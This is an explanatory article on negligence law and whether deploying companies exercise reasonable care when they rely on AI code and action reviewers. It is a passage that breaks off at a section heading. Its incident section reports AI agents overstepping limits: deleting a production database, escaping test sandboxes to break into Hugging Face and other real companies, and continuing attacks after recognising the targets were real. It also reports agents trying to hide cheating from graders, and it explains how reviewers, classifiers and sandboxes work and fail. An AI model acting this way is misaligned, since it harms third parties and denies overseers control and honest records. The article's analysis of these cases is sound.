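# When Does Relying on AI Reviewers Count as Reasonable Care in Security Failures?

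## What is an AI reviewer, and what does the law mean by reasonable care?

An AI reviewer is a model that checks code, actions or records and approves, blocks or flags them. Companies increasingly use them to check the work of AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as running commands or changing code. If the reviewer misses something, the result can be a security failure, in which data or systems are exposed, destroyed or opened to unauthorized people. People harmed by the failure may sue, and in the United States and England the usual claim is negligence, which means liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take the reasonable care they owed to the injured person. The legal question is then whether relying on an AI reviewer was reasonable care, and the answer depends a good deal on what kind of checking the reviewer did.

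Up to three businesses are involved in such an arrangement. The developer builds the model, the deployer uses the agent, and the review vendor sells the AI reviewer. One firm can fill all three roles. OpenAI, for example, builds the coding agent Codex, supplies the reviewer that comes with it, and uses both in its own engineering work, as it described in an account of its security controls (OpenAI, 2026).

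### The jobs AI reviewers do

Programmers who work on the same product share a copy of its code, and code review is the check on a change before someone merges it into that copy. *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes how the network company Cloudflare uses AI reviewers for this check. Several specialized models read the change, one for security and others for performance, documentation and so on. The security model's instructions list what to flag, such as passwords written into the code or ways around a login, and what to ignore, such as risks that depend on unlikely preconditions. A coordinating model then removes duplicates, drops findings it rates as speculative and issues a verdict. A single critical finding blocks the merge, but a single warning in an otherwise clean change does not, because Cloudflare deliberately designed the system to favor approval. Changes to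 files that handle logins or encryption always get the full set of reviewers. A human reviewer in a hurry can force approval by commenting "break glass".

Ordinary automated tests, unlike AI reviewers, pass or fail a change by a set rule. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's code, advises teams to keep running such checks on AI-written code, including unit tests, dependency checks and scans for leaked passwords. An AI reviewer can catch faults for which nobody wrote a rule, but nobody can predict exactly which ones. A human colleague may also know why the system was designed as it was. Cloudflare says its AI reviewers lack that knowledge and can't confirm that a change leaves other systems working, and it does not present them as a replacement for human review.

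Other reviewers judge what an agent is about to do. A coding agent often works in a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and the network addresses it can reach. To go beyond those limits, the agent would normally have to wait for a person to click "approve". OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes an alternative in Codex, where the request goes to a second agent instead. The second agent receives a condensed record of the session and the exact action proposed, and returns a verdict with reasons. If it denies the request, the first agent has to find a materially safer route or stop and ask the user. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", which is accurate because the sandbox's limits stay the same. But the swap is a large change for a company that turns the feature on, because requests that used to wait for a person no longer do.

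Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a similar arrangement called auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories, here "allow" and "block") that acts as "a substitute for a human approver". The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations of those commands so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve them. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026. The announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

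Neither product reviews every action. Codex doesn't send the reviewer actions that the sandbox already permits. Claude Code lets edits inside the project folder skip the classifier, on the reasoning that people can inspect them later through version control, which records every change to the code.

Log review happens after an agent has acted. At OpenAI, the coding agent Codex logs prompts, approvals, commands and blocked network requests. When security software on an employee's machine raises an alert, an AI triage agent reads those logs to work out what the user asked for and what Codex did. It passes its analysis to the security staff, who decide whether the behavior was normal, an innocent mistake or something worse. Unlike a fixed limit or a human approver, this kind of reviewer cannot block an action, because the action is already over. It also depends on the logs being intact. *Careful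 adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with five other agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends a fixed limit to protect them, which is to keep agents where they have no write access to logs.

AI reviewers also sort security alerts. Security software produces more alerts than analysts can easily read, and many are false alarms. Microsoft offers an agent that examines each alert of the types it supports, closes those it classifies as false alarms, and leaves the rest open for an analyst, explaining each decision in writing. A company can also use a tuning rule to close every alert that fits a fixed description, whereas the agent weighs the evidence for each alert. Leaving a false alarm open wastes an analyst's time, but closing an alert about a real attack is more serious, because no person will consider it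 unless someone reviews the closed alerts.

### Fixed limits and human approval

Withholding a password is one of the simplest fixed limits. An agent without the password to the customer database cannot log in to it, whatever instructions it has picked up and however a reviewer would have judged the attempt. A reviewer judges each case separately and may reach a different verdict on a slightly different case. OpenAI states that Auto-review is "not a deterministic security guarantee". Companies can combine fixed limits with a reviewer. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's configuration guide, deny rules apply before the classifier and block the action regardless of what the classifier would decide.

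Fixed limits also have faults. Somebody has to set them correctly and keep them current, and Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring. A fixed limit also can't distinguish a good use of a permission from a bad one. The six agencies imagine an agent with wide write access for installing software updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both because its permissions allow both. A reviewer that read the request might have objected to cleaning up the logs.

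A human approver can know things that aren't in the record, can later explain why they said yes, and is accountable for that decision. One developer GitHub quotes says he cleans up an agent's code before his name appears on it, and GitHub itself tells developers, "Once you commit code, you're responsible for it." But human approval is not necessarily careful. Anthropic built auto mode partly because people who face constant prompts stop paying attention to what they approve.

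The six agencies recommend using all of these measures together. An agent should have only the privileges its task needs, a second agent should check new tasks against policy before they run, and a person should approve actions that are high-impact or hard to reverse. The agencies accept approval by several agents when the stakes are moderate, but want a person to approve as well when they are high. They also want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need human approval. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again listed limited permissions, human approval and continuous monitoring as separate measures. An AI reviewer can do some of the monitoring, but on this advice it does not replace limited permissions or human approval.

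### A running example

An online retailer uses a coding agent to write changes to its website. An AI reviewer from an outside vendor checks each change before it is merged, and the retailer lets approved changes merge without human review. The agent rewrites the page where customers view their orders and leaves out the check that an order belongs to the customer asking for it. The reviewer approves the change, it goes live, and strangers read customers' names, addresses and purchases until someone notices.

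The retailer is invented, but the flaw is ordinary. The security firm Tenzai tested whether coding agents reliably produce secure code, and all the agents it tested introduced significant vulnerabilities. Bloomberg Law's *'Vibecoding' Privacy Risks Require Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2026) gives the example of a mistake that would let outsiders see any shopper's orders. "Vibecoding" is the practice of having AI write software from plain-language instructions. Bloomberg Law reported that, as of May 2026, no federal court had addressed a data breach that exploited software made this way.

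The leak came through the finished website, which has to read customer records to work, so withholding the database password from the agent would not have helped. An action reviewer like those in Codex or Claude Code would probably never have examined the edit, because the agent was changing files inside its own project. A fixed limit could have worked, either as a database rule that returns only the logged-in customer's own records or as an automated test that tries to open another customer's order and blocks the change if the order opens. The retailer had neither, so the code reviewer was its only safeguard against the mistake.

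### What a customer would have to prove

A customer who sues the retailer for negligence must prove four things. The Arizona Supreme Court listed them in *Quiroz v. ALCOA*, and nearly every American state uses the same list. Applied to the retailer, they are:

- Duty: the retailer owed the customer reasonable care.
- Breach of duty: the retailer took less care than that.
- Causation: the lack of care led to the harm.
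- Damage: the customer suffered a loss that the law recognizes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* explains that the customer has to show that each element of the claim is more likely than not. A civil jury hears such cases in the United States, while in England a judge almost always does.

The claim fails if any of the four is missing. If a competent engineer would also have overlooked the missing check, the lack of a human reviewer did not cause the leak. In *Negligence & AI*, Och (2026), a litigator at Hogan Lovells, thinks causation may be the hardest element for plaintiffs in AI cases, partly because a model's output varies with its prompt and developers keep changing the model. Damage is also a problem for a customer who has lost only money, because negligence law generally does not compensate financial loss when the defendant has not injured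 the claimant or damaged their property. But the quality of the AI reviewer matters mainly to breach.

Reasonable care is the care that a reasonable person or company would take in the same circumstances, and an honest effort can fall short of it. In the leading case, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a farmer was warned that his hayrick might catch fire by itself. He tried his best to reduce the risk but made it worse, and the fire spread to his neighbor's cottages. The court accepted that he had acted to the best of his abilities and still held him liable. So the retailer cannot avoid liability just by showing that its engineers sincerely trusted the AI reviewer. The jury has to decide whether a reasonable company would have trusted it without any other check.

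To decide whether care was reasonable, American courts often look to the Restatements, summaries of the common law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. H2O's *Breach of Duty*, a chapter in an open casebook, reproduces the test from the third Restatement of Torts. The primary factors are the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of the precautions that would remove or reduce the risk (the Hand formula puts the same comparison into symbols). "Foreseeable" means that the court judges the retailer by what it knew or could have found out when it relied on the reviewer's approval alone, not by what everybody learned from the leak.

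Foreseeing the general kind of harm is usually enough. For Och, the central question is whether reasonable actors should have anticipated the category of risk and taken proportionate steps against it. Nobody at the retailer needed to predict a missing check on the orders page. Companies that build AI reviewers admit that these tools let some dangerous changes through. OpenAI warns that Auto-review can make mistakes, especially in adversarial or unusual contexts, and Cloudflare publishes a list of what its reviewers struggle with. Given such warnings, a deployer will have trouble calling a miss unforeseeable, though it can still argue that the miss was unlikely or that preventing it would have cost too much. Och also notes that a risk that was unforeseeable one year may be foreseeable the next.

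The leak alone does not prove that the retailer was careless. Careful drivers sometimes injure people, and negligence law leaves those losses with the injured. Similarly, a Bloomberg Law article notes that defendants can defeat negligence claims over data breaches by showing that they took reasonable precautions. Matthew Wilson, a lawyer who represents plaintiffs, told Bloomberg Law in the same article that how a data breach came about hardly matters to the law, because "it shouldn't have happened regardless of how it happened". He may well be right about how a jury would feel, but he leaves out that negligence requires a breach of duty.

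### Strict liability and regulators

Wilson's version is closer to strict liability, under which the defendant pays whether or not it was careful. The 2003 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* explains the difference with dynamite and cars. People who blast with dynamite have a duty not to injure anyone by blasting, however carefully they do it, while drivers have a duty only not to injure anyone by driving negligently. If the law treated coding agents like dynamite, the customer would still have to show that the agent's change caused her loss, but the retailer's reasons for trusting its reviewer would be irrelevant.

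Negligence differs from strict liability in that the defendant can plead that it acted as a reasonable person would have. Negligence does not require moral blame, since the farmer did his best and was still at fault in law.

All of this concerns a private lawsuit, in which the injured customer sues and, if she wins, receives money or occasionally a court order. A regulator acts for the public, under powers a statute gives it. It may investigate before anyone has sued, or where no customer could prove a loss, and depending on the statute it may seek a penalty or a change in the company's practices. The statute also sets the legal test, which need not be negligence, so the retailer could face both proceedings over one leak and win only one. Private suits matter more in the United States than they otherwise might, because Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law that injured people can sue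 under. Och observes that plaintiffs are turning to older claims such as negligence.

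## What security failures have AI agents caused so far?

According to published accounts, most of the best-documented security failures that AI agents caused in 2026 involved an agent that could reach something it should not have been able to reach, usually because someone had set a limit wrongly or had never set one. None of the accounts of these real incidents describes an AI reviewer approving the harmful step, whereas an AI reviewer did approve the faulty change in the retailer's leak.

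### Meta, March 2026

An engineer at Meta asked a technical question on an internal forum. A colleague had an in-house AI agent analyze the question, and the agent posted an answer to the forum without anyone's permission. When an employee followed the agent's bad advice, sensitive company and user data became accessible to engineers who weren't authorized to see it. The exposure lasted nearly two hours according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, and over two hours according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level.

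The incident put Meta's users at risk and led to a security review. A spokesperson said that nobody had misused the users' data and that Meta had no evidence of anyone exploiting the access.

Calling the agent "rogue" is fair because it posted without permission, but the word obscures the fact that a person opened up the data. That person's judgment is the only check the reports mention. Someone reading an answer on a company forum might well assume that a colleague had at least looked at it before it was posted.

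### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On April 24, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the company was using an agent for a routine task in its staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. The agent ran in the coding tool Cursor and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

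According to a post on the site Bubbles, the agent hit a mismatch in some login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It found the access token it needed in a file unrelated to its task. Someone had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting live data and didn't ask for confirmation. The command took nine seconds and erased the production database that customers were using. It also erased the backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume.

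PocketOS had a 30-hour outage after an AI coding agent deleted its production database. Its founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that some of his customers "literally cannot operate their businesses without us". PocketOS eventually recovered the data, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, although early coverage such as Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that months of consumer data were permanently lost. Railway's chief executive helped with the recovery, according to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026).

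Crane blamed both the agent and Railway. When he asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the safety rules it had broken. The Verge is right to advise some caution about details from the chatbot, since a model can write a plausible confession without any reliable record of why it acted. If the agent did have such rules, they were only instructions, which it was able to break.

The accounts mention no AI reviewer and no human approval of the deletion. A token that worked only for web domains would have prevented the deletion, and backups stored elsewhere would have greatly reduced the damage.

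### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

In July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, with some safeguards switched off to measure what the models could do without them.

The agents were looking for the answers to the test. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and those tasks dominated the messages that agents left for one another. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions. The sandbox had no direct internet access, but it was connected to an internal service that supplied software packages, and the agents used previously unknown flaws in that service to get out. They then found login details that Hugging Face users had exposed on the internet, and combined them with weaknesses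 in Hugging Face's own systems.

Between July 11 and July 13, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, counts over 17,000 individual actions in the attack and says Hugging Face reported it to law enforcement. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. At the time, the company was still working out whether the intruder had reached customer or partner data. Hugging Face was the main victim, but the agents also used an account belonging to a customer of another, unnamed company and broke into an application that a customer of the cloud host Modal was running. OpenAI says its own customers' data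 was unaffected.

The network isolation failed, but it was not the only check. People at OpenAI had several chances to intervene:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and saw cases of forbidden internet access.
- On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity on the research network. Staff traced it to the hacking test, and the on-call responders advised that the run did not need to stop.
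- On July 5, after the package service had crashed, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it with fixes and resumed the tests on July 7. Agents were back on the internet the next day, through a different flaw.

OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the agents' messages at the time, and that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. But OpenAI's staff knew about the June alert and the July takeover before the agents reached Hugging Face, so neither was apparent only in hindsight. A claimant would probably focus more on those ten days than on the previously unknown flaws in the package service.

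This case also provides the clearest evidence about an AI reviewer. Codex's Auto-review was not running during the incident. OpenAI later tried it on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. OpenAI also says that the monitor it now uses to read models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

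Both results come from tests OpenAI ran itself after the breach, and it calls the Auto-review experiments preliminary. A flag is also useful only if somebody acts on it, and in June the responders had an alert and let the run continue. The results may not help OpenAI in court either. If the reviewer works as well as OpenAI believes, OpenAI had a precaution that might have prevented the breach and left it off. OpenAI says safeguards would have spoiled the measurement. That is a good reason not to let a reviewer block the agents, but a reviewer that only alerted staff would not necessarily have changed what was measured.

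Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data, but did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until July 20, after another internal alert. OpenAI stopped the hacking tests, shut down the research model that had done most of the damage, and has since tightened its network limits and monitoring.

### Intrusions during outside companies' tests

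OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar escapes in its own records. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had entered the systems of three real organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces all six to a test environment run by Irregular, an outside evaluation company. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

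The most serious intrusion began when Irregular invented a target company whose name happened to match a real website's domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In each run, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the target was real, but it continued the attack.

In the second case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and it ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company whose scanner installs new packages to check them for malware. The package stole credentials from the scanner, and Claude used them to get further into the company's systems. The registry's own automated security removed the package after about an hour.

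In the third case an unreleased research model broke into a company's web application, later concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic had turned off the classifiers and monitoring that it uses with released models, and says they would have blocked this behavior. The models kept their safety training, but that did not prevent it. The main check that failed was the network limit, and it failed because neither company had confirmed that it existed. Anthropic concedes that testing the connections beforehand or watching the logs in real time would have exposed the problem sooner. The victims' defenses didn't help much either, since the two organizations that Anthropic had reached by the time it published its account had noticed nothing.

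Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. It promised continuous monitoring of future tests and stricter checks on its vendors. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, also lists organizational changes and a temporary halt in training.

Meta then disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during a security test. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, which had again left a model with internet access. In August, OpenAI disclosed two more cases in which its models had exceeded the intended limits of outside tests, one run by the UK government's AI Security Institute and the other by Irregular.

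Three developers had trouble in tests run by the same contractor, Irregular. None of the accounts describes Irregular as a review vendor, but Anthropic's position resembled that of a deployer who buys an AI reviewer, because it relied on another company for a safeguard and did not check that the safeguard worked. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is a sensible way to run an investigation but not an admission of legal liability.

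### US government websites, September 2026

On September 25 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used US government websites in unexpected ways. Huamani and Burke (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that the agents had read census data and public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission sites. OpenAI found no use of the commission's credentials, no access to private information and no changes to the commission's systems. By this account the episode was not a security failure, and it is included here mainly because OpenAI had not intended the agents' behavior.

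The research lab Transluce found that agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had tried a rudimentary hack on the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department found no effect on its site or databases. Transluce also found unwanted activity aimed at other federal agencies and several states, though it could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI. OpenAI said it was reviewing Transluce's findings and continuing a wider review of its agents' internet use.

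### What is known about AI reviewers in these cases

Accounts of Meta's March exposure and the PocketOS incident mention no AI reviewer. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the relevant safeguards existed but were off. These incidents are therefore evidence about missing limits and ignored warnings, but they are little help in estimating how often an AI reviewer approves something harmful.

AI reviewers may have contributed to security failures that the public doesn't know about. Companies largely decide for themselves what to publish. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI says that neither it nor the industry has a standard for reporting misbehavior by models in training, testing or use. The public cases may also be a small sample. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) mentions reports of tens of thousands of other possible examples of problematic behavior by agents.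 A reviewer's mistake is also easy to overlook. When a bug causes a website to leak orders, news coverage focuses on the leak, and outsiders may never learn that an AI reviewer had approved the code.

AI also helped the defenders. Hugging Face says it detected and analyzed the intrusion largely with its own AI, days before OpenAI knew its agents were involved.

OpenAI's investigation also found that the agents sometimes tried to hide their cheating from the automated graders that scored the tests, for instance by erasing or altering their own output. None of the attempts that OpenAI observed changed the logs its graders and monitors saw, and it found little sign that the agents tried to fool human reviewers. Still, the attempts are a warning for anyone who plans to have one model check another.

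### Who has sued

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), and later said he had no plans to sue. But in a CBS interview he said he feared the spread of attacks by agents whose creators are not accountable for them.

A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), also sued OpenAI over the breach on September 29, in San Francisco Superior Court. LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law by knowingly entering Hugging Face's systems, or causing others to enter them, without permission. It also sues under the state's unfair competition law and, Lotz reports, argues that OpenAI's practices forced the nonprofit to divert work and resources to the incident. It wants a court order against such practices. Law360's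 *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that LASST alleges OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running without proper safeguards. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

LASST also cites a California law, in force since January 2026, that bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law does not create strict liability. Defendants can still argue that their conduct did not cause the injury, or that others share the responsibility.

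California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought a second suit on November 16. Farrell (2026), in *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*, reported that Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and creating a public nuisance, which legally means unreasonably interfering with the public's rights. He wants financial penalties and an order that OpenAI change its practices. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the state had singled the company out for problems other AI firms share.

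Neither suit, as reported, is a negligence claim. LASST has to show that OpenAI acted knowingly, which is harder to prove than carelessness. Bonta's allegation that OpenAI tested a dangerous product "without proper oversight or safety procedures" is closer to the question of reasonable care, but he is acting for the public, not an injured company.

Legal experts who spoke to the Independent Tribune still expect most private suits over such breaches to rest on negligence, and say each incident makes the next easier to call foreseeable. The obvious alternative, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent. According to law firms' notes to clients, no court has decided how to establish intent when a program breaks in without a person telling it to. On August 5 a US appeals court ruled that Amazon was unlikely to win a claim under the act against the AI company Perplexity, but Perplexity's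 agents were acting for human users.

All the known suits concern Hugging Face. The car rental firms that lost their software for 30 hours in April would find it harder to win a negligence claim, because their loss was purely financial. They would probably have a stronger claim under their contracts with PocketOS.

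## Who owes a duty of care, and can it be handed to a machine?

American courts disagree about whether companies owe a duty of care to the people whose personal data they hold. The retailer's customer could therefore lose her case before anyone examines the AI reviewer.

### Customers whose data leaks

Pennsylvania would be a good state for her to sue in. In 2014, a data breach at UPMC, a healthcare group there, exposed the personal and financial information of about 62,000 current and former employees, and criminals used it to file fraudulent tax returns. According to Midpage's case summary, *Dittman, B., Aplt. v. UPMC* (2018), the employees alleged that UPMC had kept the data on an internet-accessible system without proper encryption, firewalls or authentication. UPMC replied that merely possessing data creates no duty, and that the criminals were to blame. Two lower courts rejected the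 negligence claim, but the Pennsylvania Supreme Court revived it in 2018. The court reasoned that UPMC had to take reasonable care to protect the data because it had collected the data, not merely possessed it, and had stored it where thieves could foreseeably reach it.

UPMC required its employees to provide the information, as Justia's *Dittman v. UPMC* notes, whereas a shopper can go to another shop. That difference may not matter much. Fenwick's *Pennsylvania High Court’s Dittman Ruling Makes It Harder To Dismiss Data Breach* suggests that the court may well extend the duty to everyone who collects and stores personal information, including the retailer.

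The decision also helps people who have lost only money. Courts bar many such claims, partly to stop people from using negligence to rewrite their contracts. The Pennsylvania court held that an injured person can recover financial losses if the duty exists independently of any contract, as UPMC's did. This would not obviously help PocketOS's customers, because the company's duty to keep their service running came mainly from its contracts with them. A shopper must still show some loss. The UPMC employees could point to the fraudulent tax returns, but someone whose order history strangers have read may have nothing similar.

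In Georgia she would probably do worse. McConnell sued the state's Department of Labor for disclosing his and other people's personal information, relying on an older decision that seemed to recognize a duty "to all the world" not to expose others to unreasonable risk. Midpage's *Georgia Department of Labor v. McConnell* (2019) records that the Georgia Supreme Court disapproved that reading in 2019. JD Supra quotes the court's conclusion that McConnell had not shown "a duty to protect their information against negligent disclosure". In one respect his case is closer to the retailer's leak than UPMC's is, because it concerned disclosure and not theft. But the court left some room for later claimants, since it did not consider whether other statutes might create the duty, as FBT Gibbons' *Georgia Disallows State Law Claims for Negligent Disclosure of Personal Data* points out.

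The split is less even than two opposing cases suggest. WilmerHale's *2024 Year in Review* (2025) found that traditional claims over data breaches, including negligence, survived early motions to dismiss in many instances that year, with an Alabama decision as a notable exception. California starts from a statute that makes everyone responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, according to the California Legislature's analysis *AB 316* (2025).

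### Developers, strangers and review vendors

The Modal customer whose application OpenAI's agents broke into may have had no dealings with OpenAI, but it probably has an easier argument on duty than the retailer's shopper. This is because OpenAI ran the agents that did the damage, while the shopper complains that the retailer failed to keep other people away from her data. FBT Gibbons notes that some courts in data cases have accepted a general duty to protect others from a risk the defendant created. Georgia's court would want a more specific basis.

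A developer is further removed when another company deploys its model. The fullest guidance on that situation is an English statement on liability for AI harms, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published on July 7, 2026. The barristers Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted it. The statement is not law, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts. The new statement covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, by Whittaker, who advised the drafters, lists data protection law among its exclusions. An English customer of the retailer would probably look to that law first, so for her the statement is useful mainly for its reasoning about negligence.

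A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports the taskforce's view that a company that makes a tool for reading medical scans may owe patients a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, would harm people and would be hard for radiologists to spot. The developer of the underlying general-purpose model is less exposed to liability because it cannot foresee most of the ways others will use the model. The taskforce also thinks a company may take on a duty by sending out updates to fix risks. A&O Shearman finds this surprising, since it seems to penalize companies for being helpful, but thinks withholding updates would be riskier still.

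An AI code reviewer has much in common with the scan-reading tool. It does one task, its maker knows that it misses flaws, and those flaws are hard to see once the change is live. A vendor could argue that it sold the reviewer as an addition to human review, but that argument would be hard to make if it had advertised the reviewer as a replacement.

American law is less encouraging for the client's customers. NHS Management, which provides administrative services to nursing homes, collected data about its clients' employees and patients. Shymikka Griggs sued the company after a cyberattack, and the Supreme Court of Alabama upheld the dismissal of her case in *Shymikka Griggs v. NHS Management, LLC* (2024). She had not shown that the company owed her a duty under Alabama law, according to Justia's *Alabama Supreme Court Opinion Summaries*. The problem was what she pleaded, so a better-argued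 case might succeed. A duty may be harder to establish for a vendor whose model reads only source code, because such a vendor usually never handles the personal data that NHS Management held.

The second Restatement of Torts has a rule that fits the review vendor better. Someone who performs a service for a client and should recognize that it protects other people can owe those people reasonable care, for instance if the harm resulted from the client's reliance on the service. The rule covers physical harm, so it would help an injured patient more than the shopper.

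Between the vendor and the retailer, the contract decides most questions, including any cap on what the vendor pays.

### "We left it to the reviewer"

Suppose the retailer accepts that it owed its customers reasonable care but argues that it delegated the checking to a reviewer, and that the reviewer failed.

This argument often works when the reviewer is a human contractor. In the United States and England, a business that hires a competent independent contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's negligence. If the retailer had paid a security firm to read every change, and one of the firm's engineers had carelessly approved the faulty one, the customer would usually have to sue the firm. The retailer would be liable only for its own carelessness, such as hiring a firm it knew was incompetent.

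The rule makes sense because the firm, unlike a model, is a legal person that can owe a duty and pay damages. Nobody can be vicariously liable for a model, as an employer can be for an employee, because vicarious liability requires another legal person who is liable in the first place (Mishcon de Reya, *AI and liability*, 2026). An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly. American judges have started from a similar premise. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) wrote of a shopping agent that "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". He was interpreting a hacking statute and left negligence claims open, but a court seems unlikely to treat the same software as a person in a negligence claim.

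The retailer would do better to argue that its contractor was the review vendor, which is a company. Whether that works should depend on what the vendor sold. A vendor that undertook to review the retailer's code and used a model to do it looks like a contractor. If the retailer bought a subscription and set up the reviewer itself, it was reviewing the code with someone else's tool, just as a driver who uses a parking sensor is still parking the car. Most AI reviewers on the market look more like this kind of tool. Smith found "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents, so a court would be reasoning by analogy in either case.

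Even as the vendor's client, the retailer would be responsible for its own actions, including its decision to merge changes on the reviewer's approval alone.

The retailer must still take care in choosing, testing and supervising the tool. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) reports that the taskforce expects English courts to ask which AI the defendant deployed and tested, whether it took reasonable steps to select a model, and whether using AI was reasonable at all. The taskforce is stricter with professionals such as lawyers and doctors, and considers them likely to be in breach if they fail to investigate a new or untested system or to oversee what it produces. A court need not hold a retailer to the same rules, but it could easily ask similar questions, such as whether anyone planted a missing ownership check in a test change to see if the reviewer caught it, and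 whether anyone read a sample of approved changes afterwards. A retailer that switched off human review because a demonstration went well would struggle to defend that decision in court.

A retailer that can justify its reliance on an AI reviewer could win its case. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) considers a doctor who reasonably relied on an AI tool that turned out to be wrong. The doctor would argue that there was no breach of duty, and the patient would have to consider suing whoever developed or supplied the tool. A careful retailer could make the same argument. It still owes the duty when it leaves the work to the reviewer, but doing so may be a reasonable way of meeting that duty.

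### When reasonable care is not enough

Some duties are non-delegable, meaning the holder stays liable even when someone or something else does the work. A hospital owes its patients such a duty, and an employer owes its staff a safe system of work. In an example the taskforce added to its final statement, an NHS trust, a public body that runs hospitals in England, buys an AI diagnostic tool from an outside developer, and a defect in the tool harms a patient. Mandagere explains that the trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer, because diagnosis is integral to the care the trust took on. According to A&O Shearman, the trust could be liable even if it had taken all reasonable steps to keep patients safe. It could then try to recover some of the money from the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978.

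The leading English case on delegating a duty of care is *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), about a school swimming lesson that a contractor ran. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) summarizes the rule as making a defendant who outsources an integral part of its functions liable for the contractor's negligence in performing that part. But a diagnostic tool can be wrong even though its developer was careful, and then it is unclear whose negligence the trust is liable for. A court might ask whether a competent radiologist would have made the same mistake. That seems the fairest solution, since otherwise a patient's rights would depend on whether a person or a program read her scan.

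The non-delegable duty also saves the patient a lot of work. According to an article in the legal database i-law, a patient who instead challenges the hospital's decision to contract with an AI provider would need the supplier's evidence as well as oversight and audit data, and this is probably the claim of last resort.

A non-delegable duty is unlikely to help the retailer's shopper. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin call such duties rare, giving as examples prisons, care homes and schools, where people depend on the defendant for their safety. Typing an address into a checkout page involves little of that dependence. American courts have their own list of non-delegable duties, such as those covering especially dangerous work, but the UPMC employees did not need one because they accused UPMC of its own carelessness.

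### What California's AB 316 rules out

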